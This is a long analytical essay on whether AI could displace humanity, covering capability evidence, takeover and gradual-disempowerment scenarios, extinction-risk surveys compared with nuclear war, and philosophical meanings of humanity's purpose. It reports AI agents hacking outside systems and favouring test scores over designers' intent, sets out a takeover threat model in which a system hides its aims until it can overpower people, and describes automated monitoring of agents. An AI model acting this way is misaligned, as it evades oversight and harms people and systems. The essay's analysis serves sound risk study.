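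The evidence is clearer in mathematics. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. The commentator thezvi adds in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Generations of the best mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, so machines are already ahead of people, or at least indispensable to them, in one of the hardest things people do.

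### Why finishing long tasks isn't displacement

Computers can check proofs and can usually check whether programs run, so mathematics and programming are suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding right answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that recent AI progress has accelerated mainly in these two fields, and says it may not have accelerated as much in work whose quality is harder to check.

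METR's November tests included some of that work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers asked AI models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to work on and telling good arguments from bad ones are a large part of governing anything.

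METR warns against reading its time horizons as forecasts about jobs. Its tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has written down. The human testers were also new to each task. An employee who has spent five years on a project may do in an hour what takes a skilled newcomer a day.

Even a machine that could do every job would not govern as long as people decided what it worked on, owned what it produced and could order it to stop. Machines could displace people only if they gained control of property, weapons and law, or if people became unable to exercise the control they had.

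### Is intelligence a ladder?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that the idea of machines "smarter than humans" rests on a mistake. He thinks minds differ along many dimensions, rather than sitting on the single ladder people picture, with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and superintelligence above them. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people could not, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than anyone. He expects AI to produce many strange kinds of mind, each good at some things and poor at others.

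The results of 2026 fit this picture well. The same generation of models that proved the Riemann hypothesis couldn't design a useful test. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

But Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow. If one mind beats another on every dimension, it is more capable however the dimensions are weighted. Bostrom already defines superintelligence this way, field by field rather than on a single scale. A machine could also threaten people's position without being better at everything, if it beat them at engineering, strategy, persuasion and running organisations.

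Kelly also reported that the experts he had asked knew of no measure on which AI's intelligence was growing exponentially. Time horizons are now such a measure for software tasks, and METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons themselves differ greatly between fields. If AI keeps improving in its weak fields too, its uneven abilities will delay the point at which machines lead in every field, but won't prevent it.

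Another of his objections has held up better. Thinking alone doesn't cure diseases, because someone has to do the experiments, and those take time. This objection is weakest in mathematics, which may be one reason AI has advanced so fast there.

### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor grant that AI may become as important as electricity. But factory owners took about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, over decades, and slowest where mistakes can kill people. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power it has over its surroundings. For example, a highly capable model can't spend money if it has no access to a bank account. They expect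 that much human work will shift to supervising AI, and that people can stay in control by restricting, monitoring and auditing it.

One reply is that software needs no new buildings. A company that wants AI to do more can often give its agents wider permissions, and the agents can help rewrite the company's other software to suit them. By Anthropic's own figures, the share of its research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. But AI is easier to introduce at an AI company than at a hospital or almost anywhere else. The more troubling reply is that the feedback loop could run inside a few AI companies before the rest of the economy had changed much, in which case slow adoption in places like hospitals would offer no protection.

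The events of 2026 don't fully support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to the gap between METR's time horizons and real work, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. But their confidence in monitoring and restriction looks less justified after a year in which AI agents repeatedly got into computer systems they weren't allowed to access. Their argument also counts mainly against sudden change, and people could still lose influence gradually if AI took forty years to spread.

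### Seizure of power by misaligned systems

Machines could displace people by at least five routes, which may combine. In the best-known one, a company trains a system that has aims its makers never intended. The system works out that these aims, like almost any long-term aims, would be easier to achieve with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off. It behaves well while people can still stop it. Once it can defeat them, perhaps together with many copies of itself, it breaks into computer networks, builds weapons or pays people to help.

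The seizure can succeed only if all of this happens. A system that cares only about its current task has little reason to take over a country. If it can't hide its plans, its makers have a chance to catch it. It would also need people at first to run power stations, mines and chip factories. That dependence, which Butler relied on, would protect people only until robots could do the work.

AI agents have already acted against their makers' wishes, both in laboratory tests and outside them. In 2026, several hacked into outside systems. Mother Jones links one attack to a tendency to put high test scores ahead of what the designers wanted. This misalignment is short-sighted, since an agent can cheat on a test without having any goal beyond it. But the attack shows that capable systems can pursue the wrong goal and that the precautions around them can fail.

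A fast feedback loop could make such faults harder to correct, because each model would help shape the next. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic worries that rare cases of misalignment could become more common and less well understood until people lost control.

Anthropic's main safeguard is an automated monitor that checks every action its agents propose before they carry it out. Mint reports that in August 2026 the monitor blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Many of the blocked decisions may have been harmless mistakes. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people see only the 50 or so most urgent. Machines therefore do nearly all the monitoring, and the safeguard would be much weaker if the monitoring systems had the same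 faults as the agents.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, expects that AI systems that had been through the full feedback loop could very easily overpower human civilisation in a conflict. No existing system is anywhere near that capable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Forecasts of how likely a takeover is vary widely.

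### Competition that rewards reliance on machines

People could also lose control without any machine disobeying them. Suppose two rival firms each make a profit of 10 while people check every important decision their machines make. If one firm drops the checks, it moves faster and makes 14, while its rival makes 4. If both drop them, neither has an edge, accidents become more common, and each makes 8. A firm therefore earns more without the checks whether its rival keeps them (14 instead of 10) or drops them (8 instead of 4). So both firms drop them, and each ends up making 8 instead of 10. Armies could face the same choice if keeping the checks risked defeat by a faster enemy.

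This works only if the unchecked decisions are good enough to give the firm an advantage and the firm can leave others to pay for most of the harm. Suppose a court made every firm without checks pay 5 on average for the accidents it caused. Dropping the checks would then bring in 9 instead of 10, or 3 instead of 4, so both firms would keep them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that careless firms sometimes lose business too. Uber and Cruise both abandoned their driverless taxis after serious accidents, while the more careful Waymo expanded. Armies can't rely on courts or customers, so they would need treaties that each side could verify.

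OpenAI's staff already depend heavily on machines. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62% in a month. When it asked researchers how much of their team's headcount they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40%. The company also increased its work on safety and alignment over the year, so competition hasn't entirely eliminated caution. METR's budget experiment suggests that a firm would probably have done worse if it had removed people from its harder research, at least with the models METR tested.

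Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in 2026 for a voluntary slowdown by all the leading AI companies. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed with it. A voluntary slowdown is fragile because each company that joins increases what the others stand to gain by staying out.

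### Gradual disempowerment

Competition might lead each organisation to hand decisions to machines. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that society might then be unable to take those decisions back. In their account, institutions serve people partly because of laws and votes, but also because they depend on people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, companies need workers and customers, and cultures need people to make and pass on ideas. If machines can do these things better and more cheaply, institutions can prosper without taking much notice of people. People who lose influence in one area can also lose it in another, as when companies that run on machines use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them.

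Suppose a state raises 100 a year, 80 from taxes on people's work and 20 from taxes on companies run by machines. A minister proposes to save 10 by cutting schools and clinics. Workers would become sicker and less educated and earn 15% less, so the state would lose 12 in taxes on their work and end up 2 worse off. The minister drops the plan because it would lose money, regardless of her views about the poor.

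If machines take over most of the work, the state still raises 100, but only 5 of it comes from people's work. The same cut now saves 10 and loses 0.75, so the state gains 9.25. Strikes also lose force. A strike that halves people's work for a year now costs the state 2.5 instead of 40. The state gains from the cut once people's work brings in less than about 67, so the incentive changes long before workers become unimportant.

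The state need not make the cut. It might be far richer than before and give everyone a generous income, and voters could dismiss a government that didn't. The outcome depends on whether formal powers such as the vote survive once people have no economic leverage. Pensioners are an encouraging case, since they do little paid work and governments still court them, but they live among workers who expect to be old themselves. States that live on oil are a closer comparison. Norway was a firmly established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while several oil monarchies that raise little in tax from their citizens give them little say in government. If these states are a good guide, strong institutions can survive the loss of economic leverage, provided they are established beforehand.

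No state has yet gone through the change that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In rich countries, income taxes and social insurance contributions still bring in about half of all tax revenue. Machines would also have to replace people in nearly all work, because people who were still needed for essential jobs could bargain. Governments could slow the process by giving every citizen a share in the companies that own the machines, or by reserving certain offices for humans. Loyal AI advisers might also help by warning people early that they were losing influence. The change could happen without an intelligence explosion or a machine with hostile aims, so evidence that progress is slow, or that alignment works, doesn't rule it out.

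### Voluntary handover

People might instead deliberately give machines authority, because they expected machines to govern better or thought every alternative was worse. By December 2026 commentators were arguing about "handoverism", the view that people should do this. In *AI #197*, thezvi opposes it but thinks that once a superintelligence exists, there will be very strong pressure for a handover, and that all the known alternatives look even worse in some way. Some critics accuse Anthropic of planning a handover, an accusation Amodei has answered at length. thezvi thinks the company has no plan.

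People could hand over control to machines gradually. An official who wrongly overrules a machine with an excellent record will have to answer for the mistake, while one who wrongly follows it can point to that record. Officials who want to keep their jobs will therefore overrule the machine less and less, until their power to do so is only formal.

Handing power to machines would displace humanity only if people trusted the machines, rightly or wrongly, and the holders of power agreed to give it up, which they seldom do. The transfer would also have to be hard to reverse. Parliaments have given central banks control of interest rates, for example, but they can take it back by passing a law, and there are economists who could do the job. Laws could require fresh consent to each delegation every few years, and governments could keep enough trained people to resume the work. Even then, a superintelligence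 might become so much better at governing that taking power back would be disastrous, though still legal and possible.

No country has yet handed its government to a machine. There is evidence of delegation on a smaller scale, for example in Anthropic's research, and some people expect it to go further. Whether a handover would be right is a separate question, because people could choose one freely and still be mistaken.

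### Merger with machines

Moravec, like de Garis's Cyborgs, hoped that people could keep up by becoming partly or wholly machine. Brain implants already let some paralysed people speak through a computer, at up to about 80 words a minute in trials published in 2023, roughly half the speed of ordinary conversation. These implants restore an ability that most people have, whereas an implant that kept people level with AI would have to improve their thinking, and keep improving it as fast as the machines improved. AI companies release new models every few months, and few people would want brain surgery that often to upgrade an implant.

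The human part of a merged mind would also have to contribute something, and the history of chess is discouraging. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. Then the programs got so good that the person had almost nothing to add. If the same happened in other fields, merged minds that kept less of the person would do better, and competition would favour them.

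Uploading a whole mind would avoid the need for implants, but the science is far behind. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of the information needed to run a brain on a computer. Very capable AI might speed up the research enormously, but then the machines would come first, and people would have to stay in control of them until the merger happened.

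## Is the danger comparable to nuclear war or ecological collapse?

Whether AI is as dangerous as nuclear war or ecological collapse depends on how likely each catastrophe is, how much it would destroy, and whether the losses are of the same kind. AI could rank above nuclear war on one of these measures and below it on another.

The best-known comparison is the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, as well as nuclear scientists and climate scientists.

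The press release's headline goes further and puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The statement gives no probabilities and doesn't say the two dangers are equally large. A city can give priority to both fires and floods even if floods are much rarer. The statement also doesn't mention climate change or ecological collapse, so it supports only part of the comparison.

### How likely is each catastrophe?

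In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance that nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years at about 1 in 1,000. Such catastrophes include some that people would survive. He gave climate change the same figure, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). His figure for AI was 1 in 10, a hundred times higher. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

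Ord (2024) judged in *The Precipice revisited* that climate risk was falling, because countries had made progress on emissions and extreme warming looked less likely. He thought the risk of nuclear war had grown since Russia invaded Ukraine.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected estimates from 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. Participants debated in teams, and the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median estimate for the period up to 2100.

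| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that danger |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Both groups thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely to cause a catastrophe. Dividing the superforecasters' median for extinction by their median for catastrophe suggests that roughly 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 18% of AI catastrophes. Forecasters pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on remote Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra. A hostile AI could seek those people out, although some forecasters doubted that it would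 have much reason to.

There were only 13 nuclear experts and about 30 AI experts. The tournament had no separate question about extinction from climate change, so it has no forecast to compare with Ord's guess.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a different panel about AI in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Machines that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis already exceed the slow scenario in mathematics, but they fall far short of the rapid one in physical work. The experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI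 if progress was rapid, and about 30% if it was slow.

AI researchers have given higher figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey put three versions of the extinction question to different groups.

| What AI researchers estimated | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
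|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI causes such an outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. All three questions count disempowerment as well as extinction, so a researcher could answer 10% while expecting hardly anyone to die.

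Some recent warnings concern extinction alone. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He was worried about a future superintelligence and rated the risk from current models as low. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disagrees. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he calls AI doom "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust.

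### Why the estimates are weak evidence

The researchers' answers are inconsistent. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10% for loss of control of AI but 5% for AI in general, even though the second risk includes the first. Each question went to a different, randomly assigned group, so the wording probably explains much of the gap.

The public is even more sensitive to wording. In a survey that accompanied the tournament, the public's median estimate of extinction risk from AI fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect could have influenced their respondents, though they expect it to be smaller in people with mathematical training.

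Who answers also affects the results. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. In the tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of people who chose to attend a talk at Harvard, is an extreme case, with a median answer to a similar question of between 40% and 60%.

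People also copy one another's numbers. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates for AI, and four of them were exactly 5%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the same question the human researchers had answered. The models' median was 10%, with nine-tenths of the answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers were far more spread out, with the middle nine-tenths running from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, in which case their agreement is not additional evidence.

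Past forecasts about AI have often been wrong. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. One of those, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved after three years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both underestimated AI progress, so their records don't show which group to trust about extinction.

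The mistakes do suggest that the superforecasters' figure for AI was too low by their own reasoning. They more than quadrupled it when told to assume that AI with broadly human abilities would arrive by 2070, which looks much more likely now than it did in 2022. But faster progress alone doesn't show that powerful machines would kill anyone. That was part of the two groups' disagreement, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views.

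Estimates for nuclear war aren't much firmer, despite almost 80 years of experience. Published figures for the chance that it ends humanity this century, or does comparable damage, range from 0.005% to 1.58%, a factor of about 300. History does little to narrow the range. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible yearly chance at 3/*n*. Nuclear weapons had killed far less than 10% of humanity in the 77 years before the tournament, so the yearly chance of their killing that many could be anywhere from close to zero to 3/77, or almost 4%. At the upper limit, the chance of it happening in the 78 years to 2100 would be about 95%.

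Hinton, whose estimate for AI is 10% to 20%, said anyone who gives such a number is making "a wild guess". That is a good reason to ignore the difference between 5% and 10%, and perhaps even Ord's factor of 100. The estimates still show that many people who have thought about both dangers consider AI the more likely cause of extinction, and that few of them consider the risk negligible.

### How much would be lost?

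If humans die out, successors might still realise some of the value that humanity's future would have had. Let *p* be the chance that a danger ends the human species, and *s* the share of that value that successors would realise. The expected share lost is then *p* × (1 − *s*).

A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave no successors, so *s* would be 0. Suppose *p* is 0.1% for nuclear war and 10% for AI, using Ord's figures and treating them for simplicity as chances of extinction.

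| Share of value that AI successors realise (*s*) | Expected loss from AI | Expected loss from nuclear war | AI compared with nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 100 times as bad |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.1% | 50 times as bad |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.1% | 10 times as bad |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 0.1% | Equally bad |

People who think machines can't have experiences will usually put *s* at or near 0, while successionists will put it near 1 or higher. *s* could also be negative if the successors' world contained so much suffering that it was worse than an empty one.

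With the tournament's figures, the two dangers are equally bad when *s* is about 0.8. So two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about which danger is worse if they value artificial minds differently.

The formula leaves out the people who would die. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity dies out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Successors might make up for some of what is bad about Being Extinct, but they couldn't compensate the people killed in the process. Even if *s* is 1, a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance to 8 million.

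Comparing only the risks of extinction makes AI look far worse than nuclear weapons, because it leaves out wars that kill huge numbers of people without killing everyone. If each catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of humanity, the superforecasters' median forecasts imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI and 37 million from nuclear weapons. If each kills 20%, the order reverses, with about 58 million expected deaths from AI and 69 million from nuclear weapons. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive could therefore reasonably rank the two dangers about equally, even if they believe AI is five times as likely to cause extinction.

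### Are the losses of the same kind?

Torres argues that extinction differs in kind from other catastrophes. A nuclear war that killed 4 billion people would leave another 4 billion, who might rebuild their cities and have children, whereas extinction would leave nobody to recover. A death count also wouldn't measure disempowerment, because people can lose power without dying.

Ecological collapse also involves losses that the formula leaves out, because *s* measures only humanity's future. If coral reefs and rainforests disappeared, millions of species could die out, and many people would regard this as a terrible loss even if humans prospered. The damage would also be uneven. The poor already bear most of the harm from climate change, whereas human extinction would kill everyone.

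AI resembles burning fossil fuels more than it resembles nuclear war, because it has large potential benefits. People burn coal and oil for energy, and climate change is a side effect. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68.3% of respondents thought that good outcomes from AI that outperforms humans at every task were more likely than bad ones. Preventing a nuclear war would not deprive humanity of anything it should want, but giving up advanced AI might deprive it of cures for diseases.

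Some frightening estimates of AI risk include disasters that would be dreadful but much smaller than a nuclear war between great powers. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the cost threshold in 2005.

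### Proven harms and conjectures

Many people object that nuclear weapons and ecological damage have already done great harm, while extinction by AI is conjecture. Atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and scientists can measure how fast the planet is warming. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found current AI systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

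Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could show them wrong. Warnings of extinction are often too vague to test this way. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, says it is difficult to turn the design for a deadly virus into a real one. A mistake in the temperature or the order of the steps can ruin the result.

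However, extinction by nuclear war is a conjecture too. The bombs of 1945 show that nuclear weapons can destroy cities, but killing everyone would probably require a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to cause worldwide famine. Nobody has tested the models that predict this, and the tournament's forecasters disagreed sharply about them. Similarly, there is overwhelming evidence that climate change is harmful, but very little that it could kill everyone.

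Waiting for proof would also be a poor policy for any disaster that can happen only once, but governments can still ask for evidence about the steps that would lead to it. For AI, researchers can test whether models hide their intentions, evade monitoring or help people make viruses. Such tests can't confirm a 10% chance of extinction, but they could give people good reason to raise or lower their estimates.

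Some critics distrust the motives of the people who issue the warnings. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said some of the messages could be marketing as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Such a motive would make the warnings less trustworthy and is a fair reason to want independent evidence, but it would not make them false. Some forecasters were similarly suspicious of research on nuclear winter, because many of the scientists who did it had campaigned for arms control.

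### Does fear of AI distract from other dangers?

Even a real danger can get too much attention. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) argues that superintelligence has "charisma", a word the sociologist Max Weber used for leaders who seem to have superhuman powers. Almost everyone has heard of Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Climate change has no such villain, and to people in rich countries it can seem like little more than bad weather. Agar and Vilaça combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If so, people will worry less about the climate as they worry more about superintelligence.

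They distinguish intrinsic causes of worry, which are new evidence about a threat, from extrinsic ones, which are not. The television series *The Last of Us* made many viewers wonder whether a parasitic fungus could wipe out humanity. That worry had an extrinsic cause, since no species in the fungus's genus is known to infect mammals. A scientific paper documenting infected mice would be an intrinsic cause.

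Agar and Vilaça explain how people could come to worry too much about AI, but they don't show that people do, because, as they acknowledge, they don't assess how likely a hostile superintelligence is. They also wrote before AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026. By their own standard, those break-ins were an intrinsic cause for more worry. Films can also make people worry too little, because a warning that sounds like the plot of *The Terminator* is easy to dismiss as science fiction.

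The idea of a finite pool is most convincing for a single person. Humanity's more than 8 billion people can divide the work, as Agar and Vilaça acknowledge. A climate scientist doesn't have to stop working because someone else is studying AI. But newspapers have only one front page, and parliaments have time for only so many laws. Jecker (2024) argues that headlines about existential risk draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* make the same complaint, citing discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

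The competition is less severe where one measure helps with several problems. A law giving outside auditors access to AI models could help them find models that discriminate against job applicants as well as models that deceive their makers. Keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear missiles would reduce the danger from both technologies.

How to divide limited money also depends on how much people already spend on each danger. At the start and end of the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing such disasters. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought it very unlikely to cause extinction. At the end, the organisers also asked how participants would divide $50 billion if nobody was yet spending anything on these dangers. The superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most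 to AI. The two answers are consistent if nuclear risk deserves more money in total but AI was more neglected in 2022. Spending on AI safety has grown since then, so the next $10,000 might now do more good elsewhere.

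## What can "What is humanity for?" mean?

According to the third premise of the four-step argument, people must ask for what purpose humanity should continue. That question has several meanings because the word "for" does. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody designed it for that. A heart is for pumping blood, whether or not anybody designed it. A holiday may be only for the pleasure of taking it. An answer to "What is humanity for?" can be true in one of these senses and false in the others.

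| Sense of "for" | An answer of this kind | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| A maker's intention | Humanity is for loving God | God made humanity with that aim |
| Biological function | Humanity is for spreading its genes | Natural selection favoured humanity over rivals because it had that effect |
| Characteristic activity | Humanity is for reasoning | A human life goes well when it consists of reasoning well |
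| Role in a larger process | Humanity is for making the universe conscious | The universe is heading that way, and humanity helps it get there |
| Shared purpose | Humanity is for exploring space | People have adopted that aim together |
| Nothing beyond itself | Humanity is not for anything | People matter as ends, whatever else they bring about |

How much difference smarter machines would make depends largely on whether humanity is for a product or an activity. On the first page of *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes ends that are activities from ends that are products, which remain when the activity is over. A shipbuilder wants a ship, so a machine that builds a better one gives him what he wanted. A dancer wants to dance, and she hasn't danced if a machine does it for her, however well. So machines might supply a product without us, but they can't replace us if humanity is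 for some activity of its own.

### A maker's intention

A watch is for telling the time, even if its owner wears it only as jewellery, because that is what its maker intended. Many religious believers think humanity has a purpose in much the same way. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on artificial and human intelligence, sets out a Catholic version. On this view, God calls people to share in his own life through knowledge and love, to love one another, and to cultivate and care for the world. The note follows the medieval theologian Bonaventure in holding that God creates to show and share his glory, not to increase it. Humanity differs in this respect from a watch, whose maker wanted something out of it.

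Smarter machines would change little about the call to love, because nobody can love God on someone else's behalf. The International Theological Commission, a body of Catholic theologians, describes each human life as a gift that becomes "a non-transferable task" in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), which Pope Leo XIV approved for publication. The commission therefore rejects any "substitution or suppression of the human" as a solution to human limits. It criticises transhumanists, who want technology to overcome ageing and even death, and posthumanists, who doubt that there is a human form worth preserving.

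Caring for the world partly means achieving results, such as clean rivers, and machines might be better at this than people. The two dicasteries welcome AI as a help in humanity's vocation, provided that human intelligence directs it. By their account, disempowerment would deprive people of part of that vocation even if machines kept every river clean.

The dicasteries also say that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or achievements, and they apply this to unborn children and unconscious people. This defends humanity's standing better than their claims about what machines lack, such as a body, empathy and moral discernment. Engineers can give a machine a body and may yet produce some of the other things, but that wouldn't reduce a worth that never depended on being the cleverest. But the dicasteries also call intelligence an essential aspect of how God made people in his image. If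 a machine came to understand and love, believers would have to ask whether God was calling it too, though this wouldn't end his call to humans.

Clarke's remark that our role may be to create God is hard to defend on this view. Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) reproduces a passage of the note in which the dicasteries quote the Book of Wisdom: "no man can form a god which is like himself".

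All these answers require that God exists and that people can find out what he intended. Someone who believes humanity has no maker must conclude that it has no purpose in this sense, though it may have one in another.

### Does somebody else's plan bind us?

In his 1971 essay "The Absurd", the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines that we learn other creatures bred the human race for its meat. "What is humanity for?" would then have a true but disappointing answer. Nagel gives two reasons why this purpose wouldn't make our lives meaningful. First, we still wouldn't know whether the lives of those creatures had any significance. Second, our role would make our lives matter to them, but it is unclear how it would make our lives matter to us.

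Nagel was writing about meaning, but his example applies equally to obligation. Someone who discovered the breeders' plan would have no duty to go to the slaughterhouse. Something similar is true of kinder plans. If a couple has a child so that someone will take over the farm, the child can understand this and still choose another career.

Nagel accepts that serving God is usually supposed to be different, since believers hope to share in God's glory, while a chicken raised for food has no share in the dinner. But he argues that people can step back from any larger purpose, even God's, and ask what the point of it is. A believer might answer that if God is perfectly good and the source of all value, his purposes are worth serving because they are good. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes God's goodness the reason to serve, and we would not have that reason to serve a planner who was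 merely powerful or clever.

Vonnegut's Shah wanted to ask a computer what people are for. A superintelligent computer might be able to report what people evolved to do, or what most of them want. But if it also assigned them a purpose, its intelligence would give it no more authority to do so than the breeders had.

### Biological function

Biologists say what things are for without assuming a maker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, the ancient physician Galen explained each part of the body by what it does for the whole organism. Some modern philosophers likewise treat a part's function as what it contributes to the system containing it.

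Others define functions by their history. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. *Function and Teleology* illustrates this with the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a throbbing noise. Hearts exist because they pump, so pumping is their function and the noise is a side effect, even though doctors find it useful. The definition covers designed objects too, since windscreen wipers are on cars because they clear water.

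Ruth Millikan tied biological functions to natural selection. On a common version of this view, a trait has the function of producing an effect if selection at some point favoured it over the alternatives because it produced that effect. *Functions* (Godfrey-Smith, 1993) found that much of the work since 1973 in effect refined Wright's idea. By 2006, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy described selection-based accounts as the mainstream view.

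A species doesn't ordinarily have a function of this kind. Hearts have one because individuals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants than those whose hearts pumped badly. The species is the population in which this selection took place, and it ordinarily isn't selected itself.

Some palaeontologists think that selection also acts on whole species. Among fossil molluscs, for example, species with wide geographic ranges tended to last longer, so a wide range might have the function of helping a species survive. But that is still a function of a trait, and it serves only the survival of the species. Selection doesn't give humanity the function of building AI, because it works on effects that have already occurred, and no ancestor of ours left more children because their remote descendants would build a superintelligence. Selection may well have favoured clever brains because they helped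 people make tools and handle their neighbours, but those would be functions of the brain.

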